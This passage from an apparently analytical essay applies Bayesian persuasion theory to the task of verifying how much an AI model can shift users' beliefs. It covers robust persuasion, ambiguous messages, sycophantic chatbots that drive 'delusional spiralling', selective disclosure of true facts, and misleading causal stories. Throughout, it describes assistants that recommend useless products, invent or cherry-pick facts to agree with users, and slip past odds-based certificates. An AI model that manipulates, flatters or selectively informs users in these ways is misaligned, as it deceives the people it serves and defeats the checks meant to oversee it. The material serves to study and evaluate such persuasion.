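and solving for s gives the formula. If the company recommended drugs with some unsafe value of ω more often than this, Nature would pick a regulator who put all their doubt on that value, and this regulator would never approve anything. If it recommended them less often, it would lose approvals for no benefit.

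Suppose that β is 0.5, α is 0.7, a* is 0.5 and safety runs from 0.1 to 1. For the least safe drug, with ω at 0.1, the formula gives

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

The company recommends the worst possible drug half the time, and the regulator approves it.

| Safety of the drug | Probability of a recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.3 or more | 100% |

Suppose instead that the company knows the regulator's prior and shares it. Both give a probability of one half to a safety of 0.7 and spread the other half evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. The company would then recommend every drug above about 0.15 and none below it. It would win approval 87% of the time, compared with 85% under the policy for an unknown prior. Not knowing the prior barely lowers the company's approval rate in this example, but it means that the regulator sometimes approves the most dangerous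 drugs.

In the published version, *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) again found that the sender hedges by persuading the receiver in more states but with a lower probability in each. She also found that both the sender and the receiver can be worse off when the sender knows less about the receiver's prior.

### One message for a mixed audience

The same policy works on regulators with different priors, as long as each assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to a safety of 0.7 or more. Comparing how much the safe and unsafe drugs contribute to a regulator's expectation after a recommendation shows why.

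Drugs with a safety of 0.7 or more exceed the standard by at least 0.2. The regulator gives them a probability of at least 0.5, so they contribute a surplus of at least 0.1. An unsafe drug falls short of the standard by 0.5 − ω, but the company recommends it with a probability of at most 0.2/(0.5 − ω), so its expected shortfall is at most 0.2. The regulator gives unsafe drugs a probability of at most 0.5, so the total shortfall is at most 0.1. The surplus is therefore at least as large as the shortfall, however the regulator distributes probability among the unsafe drugs.

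Kosterina's example is a company that wants to use a new technology without being sued by environmental groups. Any group that remains sceptical can go to court, so the company has to convince all of them. This is like letting Nature pick the prior after seeing the message instead of before, which would normally give Nature more power. The timing makes no difference here, because every receiver with a prior in the set approves after a recommendation and rejects without one. Kosterina notes that with other sets of priors or other aims for the sender, the solution can depend on the timing.

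An assistant that gives everyone the same answers could also use such a policy to persuade all its users without learning anything about them individually.

### Does ignorance make the sender more honest?

If the receiver could have any prior, Kosterina's approach would give the sender no guidance, because the worst case would be a receiver who can't be persuaded. Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, instead use regret, which compares the sender's success with that of a sender who knows the receiver's prior and threshold for acting, and how often the state is good.

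With two states, everything that matters about the receiver fits into one number, which they call optimism:

λ = p(1 − t) / [(1 − p)t]

Here p is the receiver's prior and t is the probability at which they act. If λ is below 1, it is the highest rate of false recommendations the receiver will accept. For the judge, p is 0.3 and t is 0.5, so λ is 3/7.

A sender who lies more often than λ persuades nobody, even when telling the truth, while one who lies less often misses some chances to persuade. A sender who doesn't know λ does best by choosing the rate of lying at random from a range. This is equivalent to sending many grades of recommendation, each of which persuades only receivers above a certain level of optimism.

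Suppose the prosecutor knows that 30% of defendants are guilty but isn't sure of the judge's prior. Parakhonyak and Sobolev's formulas then give the following results.

| Judge's prior | Innocent defendants reported as guilty |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 0.3 | 43% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.35 | 36% |
| Anything | 47% |

A little uncertainty about the judge's prior makes the prosecutor more truthful, because exaggerating slightly too much would lose every conviction. With a lot of uncertainty, winning over the most sceptical judges would mean giving up too many convictions from the others, so the prosecutor risks failing to persuade them. Hiding users' beliefs from an AI is therefore not a reliable way to make it honest.

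A sender who knows how often the state is good but nothing about the receiver loses at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, compared with the fully informed sender. This limit on regret is the same for a sender who knows the receiver's threshold and knows that the receiver's prior is correct, but not what that prior is. The limit rises to about 57 points for a sender who knows neither how often the state is good nor anything about the receiver.

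### Other things a sender may not know

In several models, the sender knows the prior but is uncertain about something else. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) considers a sender who worries that the receiver will hear from somebody else. In its example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. If she convicts, she gives a longer sentence the more likely a felony is, and gives the maximum once a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour.

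Suppose sentences range from 4 to 12 years. If nobody else speaks, the prosecutor does best by reporting half of the innocent defendants as guilty, for an average sentence of 9 years. But the judge is then barely willing to convict. If a hostile witness occasionally exposed a felony, guilt would become slightly less likely in all the remaining cases, so the judge would acquit in nearly all of them.

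If the prosecutor reveals everything, the average sentence is 4 years whatever a witness does. Dworczak and Pavan recommend a third policy, revealing whether the defendant is innocent but not which crime a guilty defendant committed. This also guarantees an average of at least 4 years, and the average is 6 if no witness appears. Their general rule is to choose, from the policies with the best guarantee, the one that does best if the sender's expectations are right.

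Parakhonyak and Sobolev also describe a closely related 2021 model by Hu and Weng. If the sender knows nothing about what else the receiver might have learned, revealing everything gives the best guarantee. If the sender is only slightly unsure, the standard solution is still nearly right. Parakhonyak and Sobolev add that between these extremes, the best policy may need infinitely many messages even when there are only two states.

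The sender may also not know the receiver's threshold for acting. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) studies a politician who knows only the average threshold among voters. If the prior is 1/3 and the average threshold is 0.4, the politician should reveal bad news one time in six and otherwise make every posterior from 0 to 0.8 equally likely, so that an adversary has no particular threshold to exploit. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants.

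Slight uncertainty about the receiver usually reduces the sender's payoff only a little. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) proved this in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* for uncertainty about the receiver's preferences, in almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions. A cautious sender comes close to the standard result in exactly the same problems as a regret-minimising one. In the prosecutor's problem, if the judge's prior might be as low as 0.29, the prosecutor can hedge by reporting 41% of the innocent as guilty instead of 43%, and still win a conviction 59% of the time.

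Their main exception involves a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. A recruiter who knows that the candidate is qualified is almost indifferent between offering a short contract and a long one. If the recruiter very slightly prefers the long one, the candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter very slightly prefers the short one, no evidence will persuade them to offer a long contract, and the payoff falls below 0.1.

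Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, worked out what pattern of choices would show that a sender is preparing for the worst possible leak of further information. Their new condition is that the sender's fear of leaks must not depend on which options the receiver has. Their result helps justify models like Dworczak and Pavan's but doesn't change which policies are best in them.

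### Worst for the sender or worst for the receiver

In all these models, the worst case is one in which persuasion fails, whereas a verifier worries that it will succeed too well.

Suppose a company's assistant always says "try it" when a supplement works, and people buy if they think it is at least 50% likely to work. Their priors that it works range from 0.2 to 0.4. A receiver with prior p will still believe the assistant if it also says "try it" about up to a fraction p/(1 − p) of useless supplements, by the optimism formula with t = 0.5.

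A company that wants to be sure of persuading everyone has to plan for the person at 0.2, so it can lie at most 25% of the time. A verifier who wants to limit how often anybody is talked into buying a useless supplement has to plan for the person at 0.4, who would still buy if the assistant lied 67% of the time. In symbols, the two are calculating

company: the largest value, over all policies, of [the **smallest** success rate over the priors in Γ]

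verifier: the largest value, over all policies, of [the **largest** success rate over the priors in Γ]

where success means selling a useless supplement. Widening the set moves the two answers in opposite directions.

| Priors in Γ | Highest rate of lying that persuades everyone | Highest rate of lying that persuades someone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 only | 43% | 43% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25% | 67% |
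| 0.1 to 0.45 | 11% | 82% |
| 0.01 to 0.49 | 1% | 96% |

A verifier who treated the middle column as an upper bound on the AI's influence would issue a false certificate, and a more cautious choice of Γ would make the error worse.

The same thing happens when the policy is fixed. The original migraine assistant raises the most sceptical receiver's belief only to 0.43, too low for them to buy, so the company would consider the policy worthless in the worst case. But the assistant recommends a useless supplement one time in five, and a receiver whose belief starts at 0.4 rises to 0.67 and buys it every time.

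If the certificate limits shifts in belief instead of purchases, the worst prior may again lie inside the set. Under the policy that lies 25% of the time, the largest rise in belief is from 1/3 to 2/3. The largest change in either direction is a fall from 0.4 to 0, which happens when the assistant correctly says "don't bother".

Sceptical receivers can make the company more honest but also make a bound on belief shifts harder to meet. To persuade someone with a prior of 0.01, the assistant can lie only about 1% of the time, which gives "try it" a likelihood ratio of 99. The same message would raise someone with a prior of 0.09 to 0.91.

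### What the verifier can still use

A verifier can also use the receiver's optimism, λ, as a bound. If the supplement is useless, the 1/k limit implies, under the same conditions, that no policy has more than a λ probability of bringing a receiver up to their threshold for acting. This bound rises with the receiver's prior, so the verifier only needs to know the highest prior in Γ, not the lowest, which matters most to the company. The bound is uninformative for any receivers already at or above the threshold, because they would act even if the assistant said nothing.

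The gap between 25% and 67% also shows how much an AI might gain from learning a user's prior, which a chatbot may be able to do just by talking to them. Even if the AI doesn't know the user's prior, a verifier can't rely on the lower figure, because an AI maximizing total sales might ignore the sceptics and target people with priors near 0.4.

These models also suggest that an evaluation that looked only for dramatic changes in belief could miss harmful persuasion. A sender's best policy typically leaves receivers barely convinced, so a 90% level bound doesn't stop a company that only needs people to reach 50%. In the drug example, a recommendation at most doubles the odds between any two levels of safety. A regulator who was evenly split between 0.1 and 0.7 ends up only 67% sure that the drug is the safe one, but this is enough to get the worst drug approved half the time.

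Asking receivers whether the advice helped them wouldn't reveal the problem either. The judge considers herself no better or worse off with the prosecutor's investigation than without it. In Kosterina's model, some receivers expect to gain from the company's policy and the others expect to break even. No one expects to lose, because the receivers understand the policy and could ignore it.

A receiver's expectations may be badly wrong if their prior is. Suppose only 5% of supplements work, but the receiver's prior that a supplement works is 0.4, and the assistant lies about 67% of the ones that don't work. The receiver expects half of the supplements they buy to work, but only about 7% do. The verifier can calculate this harm only with an estimate of how many supplements really work.

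### Deliberately ambiguous messages

The sender can also gain when receivers hold a set of priors. In *Ambiguous persuasion*, Beauchene, Li and Li (2019) studied senders and receivers who judge each option by its worst case. They found that the sender could often do better by leaving it unclear which policy was producing the messages, even though everyone began with the same single prior.

For example, someone gives a supplement exactly a 0.5 chance of working. Taking it is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a painkiller is worth 0.45 for certain, so they would choose the supplement. The assistant belongs to the company that sells the painkiller. Its best ordinary policy lowers the person's belief to 0.45 ten times in eleven and makes them certain that the supplement works the other time. The painkiller then sells 91% of the time.

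Now suppose the assistant shows a green or a red light. One colour means that the supplement works and the other means that it's useless, but the assistant doesn't say which is which. Whichever colour appears, the person's belief that the supplement works dilates from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The worst case for the supplement is now 0, so they always choose the painkiller.

This trick relies on dynamic inconsistency. Before seeing the light, the person could have decided to ignore it and take the supplement, which has an expected value of 0.5 under either colour code. Xiaoyu Cheng proved in *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both sides choose by the worst case and the receiver is dynamically consistent. The receiver's best plan against a set of policies is also a best plan against some single policy in that set, so the sender could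 use that policy alone and get the same behaviour. Since the sender judges the set by its worst member, the single policy is at least as good for the sender.

*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) defends the original result by showing that the receiver in Beauchêne and colleagues' model is dynamically consistent if the receiver's set of beliefs is rectangular. But in the lights example, making the set rectangular would add the belief that both colours mean "useless", even though the person was initially sure that the supplement had a 0.5 chance of working.

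Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, extended the no-gain result to a sender and a receiver who share a set of priors from the start. The proof covers two states and two actions. With more states or actions, the receiver's worst case may combine several priors, so the earlier argument no longer applies, and whether the result holds is still an open question.

Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) showed in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* that a sender who is less afraid of ambiguity can sometimes gain even from a consistent receiver. In their example, a regulator tests a bank that is equally likely to be healthy or weak. The regulator wants investors to know when the bank is healthy, but an investor who is more than 80% sure that it's weak will make a harmful speculative bet. The best ordinary test therefore reports every weak bank and a quarter of the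 healthy ones as weak, which gives the regulator a payoff of 1.25.

This is equivalent to using a perfectly accurate test 75% of the time and a test that always says "weak" the rest of the time. Suppose the regulator instead lets an unpredictable process choose between the two tests, and everybody's best guess is that it picks the accurate one 90% of the time. An investor who dislikes ambiguity gives extra weight to the useless test, because it would leave them worse off. If they act as though the accurate test had only a 75% chance, they still won't speculate after a report of "weak". Under the best guess of 90%, the regulator's payoff rises to 1.4, and so does the investor's.

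In this case, the ambiguity lets the regulator give the investor more information, so ambiguity isn't always a means of deception. Cheng and colleagues also proved that ambiguity never helps the sender when a consistent receiver has only two actions, such as buying or not buying. A verifier should be slow to rely on this result, because it assumes that people decide how they will respond to each possible answer before they ask the question, which few chatbot users are likely to do.

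The odds bound holds without that assumption. If the verifier counts the colour code as part of the state, as with the review in the magazine example, the assistant with the lights fails because its likelihood ratio has no finite cap.

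## Receivers who misjudge how the AI chooses its messages

The odds bound doesn't depend on the receiver's prior, but it assumes that the receiver knows the AI's policy. Suppose a company's assistant replies "try it" about every supplement, whether or not it works. The reply has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a verifier would certify that it can't change anybody's belief. But a receiver might mistake this assistant for the accurate one, which recommends 90% of the supplements that work and 10% of those that don't. That receiver would multiply their odds that the supplement works by 9, which raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.75.

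A better choice of Γ wouldn't have prevented this, because the receiver's mistake is about the likelihood ratio and not the prior.

### Sentences with no agreed likelihood

Real chatbots say things like "many people find it helpful". Nobody publishes the likelihood ratio of such a sentence, and sensible people could disagree about what the ratio is.

Much of the disagreement is about the source. Suppose a receiver thinks the assistant is either independent, with the accurate policy above, or paid to say "try it" every time. If they are 90% sure it's independent, the reply multiplies their odds by 4.8. If they are 50% sure, it multiplies them by 1.7, and if they are 10% sure, by less than 1.1. A receiver who suspects the assistant mostly promotes useless products would become less confident after the reply.

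Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, use a model of this kind to explain how shared evidence can polarize people. Their example is the 2018 testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh before a US Senate committee. Beforehand, 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

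In the magazine example, the verifier dealt with receivers' background beliefs by counting the review as part of the state. That doesn't work as well when the background belief is about the AI itself. The verifier can require the AI's real policy to treat all states alike, but can't control how a receiver imagines some other assistant would behave.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how far such a mistake can mislead a user. They use "delusional spiralling" to mean long chatbot conversations that leave people confident in outlandish beliefs. They cite almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project documented, including an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Many people blame such cases on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots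 to agree with their users.

In the model, a user talks to a chatbot about a claim that is either true or false, such as "vaccines are safe". Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, like headlines from that day's news. Each fact supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
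3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whichever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. (This π is a rate of sycophancy, not a prior.)
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Every user started at 50%, and the researchers counted how often the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. For comparison, they cite a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

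The first kind of user is naive and thinks π is 0. Each report multiplies this user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood only when reports for it outnumber reports for the truth by 12. If the chatbot really is impartial, the chance of this is under 0.8%, which is within the 1/k limit of 1/99.

A sycophantic chatbot makes delusion far more likely. The rate was already significantly above the impartial baseline when π was 0.1, and half of users ended up deluded when π was 1. This happens even though the model gives the chatbot no goal of persuading users. The user's opinion determines what the chatbot reports, and the report strengthens that opinion, which makes the user more likely to state it again.

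The feedback has a tipping point. If the user currently gives the falsehood a probability of q, then the chance that the next report supports it is

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × q

This is above one half when q is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. When π is 0.5, the tipping point is 60%, which a user reaches after a single misleading report. When π is below 1/6, there is no tipping point, and the user becomes deluded only through a run of bad luck.

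Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts just as often but at random, to separate the effect of feedback from that of falsehood alone. It deluded some naive users too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above 0.

This case violates the fourth assumption listed at the start, that the receiver reads the source correctly. When π is 1, the chatbot's reports depend only on what the user has said, so their real likelihood ratio is 1 and the chatbot would pass the strictest odds bound. The proof of the 1/k limit fails because it requires the odds of the falsehood to be multiplied by 1 on average. A user at 50% hears support for the falsehood half the time, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.08.

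### True facts, chosen to please

The next simulation tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. The chatbot could report only true facts, though it could still choose which of the two to report. Delusion became less common, but its rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even when π was 0.1.

If the conversation has no time limit, the model can be solved exactly for a naive user, and the rates are somewhat higher than over 100 rounds. The chance that the user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood is then as follows.

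| Rate of sycophancy (π) | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The user now misjudges how the chatbot selects facts. Suppose π is 1 and the user has just stated the falsehood. The chatbot can find at least one supporting fact 64% of the time, but if the claim had been true, it could have done so 84% of the time. A supporting fact should therefore multiply the user's odds that the claim is true by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. The chatbot presents a contradicting fact only when both facts contradict the user, so a contradicting fact should divide the odds by 2.25. The naive user multiplies or divides by 1.5 instead, and so updates too much on supporting facts and too little on contradicting ones.

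In this case the user never changes their odds by more than the real cap of 2.25 per message, so a verifier could correctly certify that cap and promise that no single reply has a large effect. But the odds of the falsehood are multiplied by 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 0.67 = 1.2 on average, so the 1/k limit fails and the verifier could not promise that users will rarely drift into a falsehood.

Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, show that true facts can also fail to inform a user who understands exactly how those facts are chosen. In their model, an agent sees two pieces of evidence in each period and must disclose one. If each piece points to the truth with probability above 1/√2 (about 71%), the decision-maker eventually learns the truth whatever the agent does. Below that threshold, an agent who knows the truth can make every disclosure uninformative.

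With an accuracy of 60%, as in the chatbot simulations, the agent can do this even if it starts out knowing no more than the decision-maker. It discloses evidence at random for seven periods while learning from the pieces it withholds. It then knows enough to stop the decision-maker from learning anything more, and their belief stays between 5.5% and 94.5% forever.

A naive user is safe from the tipping point above the same 71% accuracy, because a user who keeps stating the falsehood then hears it contradicted more than half the time. By the same reasoning, the required accuracy rises with the number of facts available, and if the chatbot can choose one fact out of ten, each must be at least 93% accurate. Real chatbots can choose from far more than ten, so requiring them to cite true sources probably gives little protection on questions where the evidence is mixed.

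### Warning the user

Another remedy is to tell people that chatbots can be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues modelled a warned user who knows exactly how the chatbot works except for the value of π. The user starts by treating every value as equally likely and learns about π and the claim at the same time.

Warned users became deluded much less often. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the scale on the paper's chart runs to 1.5% for them, compared with 60% for naive users. But when the chatbot could invent facts, the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell once π reached 0.6, because constant agreement is easy to spot. Warned users then came to ignore the chatbot, so they learned little about vaccines.

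Combining the two remedies didn't eliminate the problem. With a chatbot that reported only true facts, the rate for warned users was above the baseline whenever π was at least 0.2. True facts deluded warned users even more effectively than invented ones did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selection is harder to detect than invention.

The warned user updates correctly and has a correct model of the chatbot, but another assumption fails. The 1/k limit requires the truth to be a single state, and "vaccines are safe" now covers many states, one for each value of π. The limit therefore holds only on average, as in the three-state supplement example. The user considered every value of π equally likely, so the rate of delusion averaged over all values can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%. The rate can be higher for some values of π if it is lower for others.

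The warning therefore works because the user gives realistic values of π a reasonable weight. It would give much less protection to someone who was nearly sure that π was below 0.1 when the chatbot's real rate was 0.5. Even a low rate of delusion can affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million.

### An experiment with real people

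Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a slightly different chatbot, which produces examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. Let h be a hypothesis, h* the one the user states, and d the example the chatbot gives. A user who thinks that the examples are a fair sample has an average posterior for h of

the sum over d of [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] × [the sum over h* of p(d | h*) p(h*)]

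The second bracket is how often the chatbot gives example d, and it equals p(d), the probability that the user expected. The two cancel, leaving the sum of p(d | h) p(h) over d, which is p(h), so users' belief in h does not change on average.

Individual users, however, become more and more confident of one hypothesis or another. If the examples are enough to distinguish the hypotheses and the conversation goes on long enough, a user who starts 20% sure of a falsehood has a 20% chance of ending up practically certain of it, and the truth has no influence on the outcome. A verifier who compared average beliefs before and after would find no change.

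Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of an old puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2".

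Some participants used a chatbot instructed to confirm their guess, for instance with 8-10-12. For others, the chatbot contradicted the guess, for instance with 2-8-14, or gave sequences of even numbers from a random list. Another group used the chatbot with no special instructions.

| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
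| Confirming the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to those of the chatbot that confirmed people's guesses.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery, because the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. People also dropped out unevenly, with 16% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The task was short and abstract, and nobody had a stake in the rule about even numbers.

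A tight bound on belief change would have favoured the wrong chatbot here. The default chatbot changed people's confidence by only about five points on average, while the random sequences changed it by 57, mostly by showing people that they were wrong. The main harm came from evidence people didn't see, and such a bound doesn't measure that.

There is some evidence of feedback outside the laboratory too. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (*The Dynamics of Delusion*, 2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. The people tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusion, and the chatbots made those increases last longer.

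### Persuasion by supplying an interpretation

So far the receiver has had a fixed idea of what each message means, but an AI can also change that idea by offering a new interpretation of facts the receiver already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses this kind of persuasion. In the paper, the receiver has a default interpretation of some data and hears another from a persuader. Each interpretation assigns the data a probability in each state of the world. The receiver adopts whichever interpretation makes the data more probable overall, then updates by Bayes' rule.

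This limits what the persuader can achieve. Let p be the prior for a hypothesis H, and let D be the data. Under the new interpretation,

P_new(H | D) = P_new(D | H) × p / P_new(D)

P_new(D | H) is a probability, so it's at most 1. The receiver adopts the new interpretation only if P_new(D) is at least P_default(D). Therefore

P_new(H | D) ≤ p / P_default(D)

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that their headaches come from mould in their house, and that under their default interpretation, this month's pattern of headaches had a 10% probability. A new interpretation can raise their belief to at most 0.05/0.1, or 50%. To reach 50%, the AI has to say that mould would be certain to produce this pattern, and that without mould the pattern had about a 5% chance.

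If the AI went further and said that only mould could produce the pattern, the pattern would have an overall probability of just 5%, and the receiver would keep the default interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call such a story "too good to be true". Privacy researchers limit the same ratio of posterior to prior when they bound leakage, but here the receiver's own default interpretation sets the limit.

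If the default interpretation gives the data a probability of 5% or less, the cap disappears and the receiver can become certain. This is easy to achieve because any detailed record is improbable. A particular sequence of ten yes-or-no events, each with an even chance, has a probability of about one in a thousand. An AI that can reinterpret all ten could therefore make a receiver certain of any hypothesis whose prior probability was higher than that.

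A receiver can also believe a false interpretation over a true one. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an investor is assessing an entrepreneur who has had two failures followed by three successes. The true interpretation is that every venture has the same chance of success, which gives the next one a 57% chance. A persuader says that "this time is different" and only the last three ventures count, which gives 80%. The investor believes the persuader because the entrepreneur's record has a probability of 8.3% under the false interpretation and 1.7% under the true one. If the investor were open to any interpretation, the persuader could raise the investor's estimate to 99%.

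More data helps only if its meaning is clear. Schwartzstein and Sunderam proved that enough unambiguous data rules out any given false belief, while enough ambiguous data makes possible any belief the unambiguous data hasn't excluded. Long conversations about someone's life or feelings seem likely to produce mostly ambiguous data.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receivers are credulous in that they don't think up their own interpretations, don't discount a story because its source is biased, and ignore the fact that the persuader saw the data before choosing the story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive when receivers are more sceptical. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives one reason people might rely on other people's stories. He proved that finding a persuasive selection or framing of facts belongs to a class of problems whose solutions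 are easy to check but can be very hard to find.

The proof implies that a verifier who wants to certify that no selection of true facts would push a receiver past some threshold faces the same search, and has to be sure of not missing anything. Wojtowicz notes that some cases are easy, such as when each fact simply counts for or against the claim.

Ready-made interpretations can also break the rule that posteriors average out to the prior. In *Tailored Stories*, Chiara Aina shows that this happens when different data lead the receiver to adopt different stories. Suppose a receiver gives the migraine supplement a 0.2 chance of working, and a trial will succeed with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The receiver expects success with probability 0.28, so the cap on their belief is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 after a success and 0.2/0.72 = 0.28 after a failure. The AI can prepare a story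 for each result that raises the belief to the cap, so the belief rises either way, to an average of 0.4.

### Causal stories

A causal explanation can mislead even when it fits the data perfectly. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who chooses which variables to tell the receiver about and proposes a diagram of what causes what. The receiver sees exactly how the disclosed variables are related, so the sender can't lie about the data. A naive receiver accepts any diagram that fits, while a sophisticated one accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative.

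The naive receiver believes that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated, but the sophisticated receiver can be wrong too. In the paper's example, people with MBAs earn more only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and the higher salary. A business school wants to convince an employee that the degree itself raises pay, so it brings up a third variable, job experience.

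Experience is uncorrelated with having an MBA overall, but the two are correlated among people who earn the same. Only one diagram linking just these three variables fits this pattern, and in it the degree and experience both raise pay. The employee has reasoned carefully from accurate data but reached a false conclusion.

Correcting the mistake is harder. If the employer explains the role of ability, the degree still seems to matter to the employee, because degrees and pay are still correlated among people of equal ability. The employer has to disclose every common cause, and there could be any number of them. Burkovskaya and Starkov found that disclosing one or two well-chosen variables is often enough to establish a causal claim, but ruling one out always requires disclosing every common cause. They also found that no disclosure can convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal link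 runs in the opposite direction to the real one.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, receivers were protected because they rejected stories that fit the data too poorly. That doesn't help here, because the false diagram fits the data as well as the true one. Fact-checking the business school's claims about the data wouldn't reveal a problem either, so the verifier would have to ask what the school left out.

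### Putting a set on the likelihoods

If the verifier can't know how receivers interpret the AI, it can consider every likelihood that seems possible, as it did with their priors. Caprio and colleagues devised their extension of Wasserman and Kadane's theorem for one person who is unsure how the data arise, but the verifier can use the same formula for a population whose members each have their own view of the AI.

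For two states, the theorem has a simple form. Let p be the highest prior in Γ, let a be the highest probability that any receiver gives to the message if H is true, and let b be the lowest probability that any receiver gives to it if H is false. Then

largest posterior = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

For the smallest posterior, p is the lowest prior, a is the lowest probability and b is the highest. With more states, the theorem finds the largest posterior by using the highest likelihood in each state where H is true and the lowest in each state where H is false, and averaging them with Choquet integrals as before.

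The range widens quickly. Suppose the original migraine assistant says "try it" with probability 0.6 if a supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't, and receivers might overestimate or underestimate each probability.

| Largest misjudgement | Highest believed ratio | Posteriors from a prior of 0.3 | Posteriors from priors of 0.2 to 0.4 | Largest shift from any prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
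| 0 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.24 to 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | No limit | 0.30 to 1 | 0.20 to 1 | 1 |

A misjudgement of 0.1 creates more disagreement than the whole range of priors from 0.2 to 0.4. A misjudgement of 0.2 makes the bound uninformative, because some receivers think that the assistant never recommends a useless supplement and so take its recommendation as proof that the supplement is useful. Errors in small probabilities have the largest effect, since lowering 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the ratio, while raising 0.6 to 0.7 increases it by only a sixth.

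Further messages can make receivers agree when they differ only in their priors. After three independent replies of "try it", receivers who know the policy and have priors from 0.2 to 0.4 end up with posteriors between 0.87 and 0.95. If they can misjudge each of the policy's probabilities by 0.1, their posteriors can range from 0.54 to 0.996.

Applying the theorem to one message at a time can also overstate the range, because it lets the same receiver misjudge the policy in a different way each time. Suppose the assistant says "try it" and then "don't bother". Taking the worst misjudgement separately for each reply gives a combined ratio of up to 5. But a receiver who expects "try it" more often must expect "don't bother" less often, so holding one view of the policy throughout limits the combined ratio to at most 2.8. The higher figure is still a valid bound, but it makes the certificate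 more conservative than necessary.

For a chatbot, it makes little sense to assume that receivers misjudge probabilities by a fixed amount, since any particular paragraph has a tiny probability in every state. It seems more natural to assume that they misjudge each probability by at most some factor c. The ratio they believe between a message's probabilities in two states is then at most c² times the real one. If the policy caps the real ratio at L, one message can multiply the receiver's odds by at most c²L, and n messages by at most (c²L)ⁿ.

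When the limit is tight, even a small c greatly lowers the real ratio that the verifier can allow. With a limit of ten points, the real ratio could be as high as 1.49 if receivers judged the policy perfectly. If they might be wrong by a factor of 1.2, a policy with that ratio could shift somebody by 19 points. To stay within ten, the verifier would have to cap the real ratio at about 1.04. At a factor of just over 1.22, no policy would pass, because a receiver could shift by more than ten points even after a message that the AI sends equally often whether the claim is true or false.

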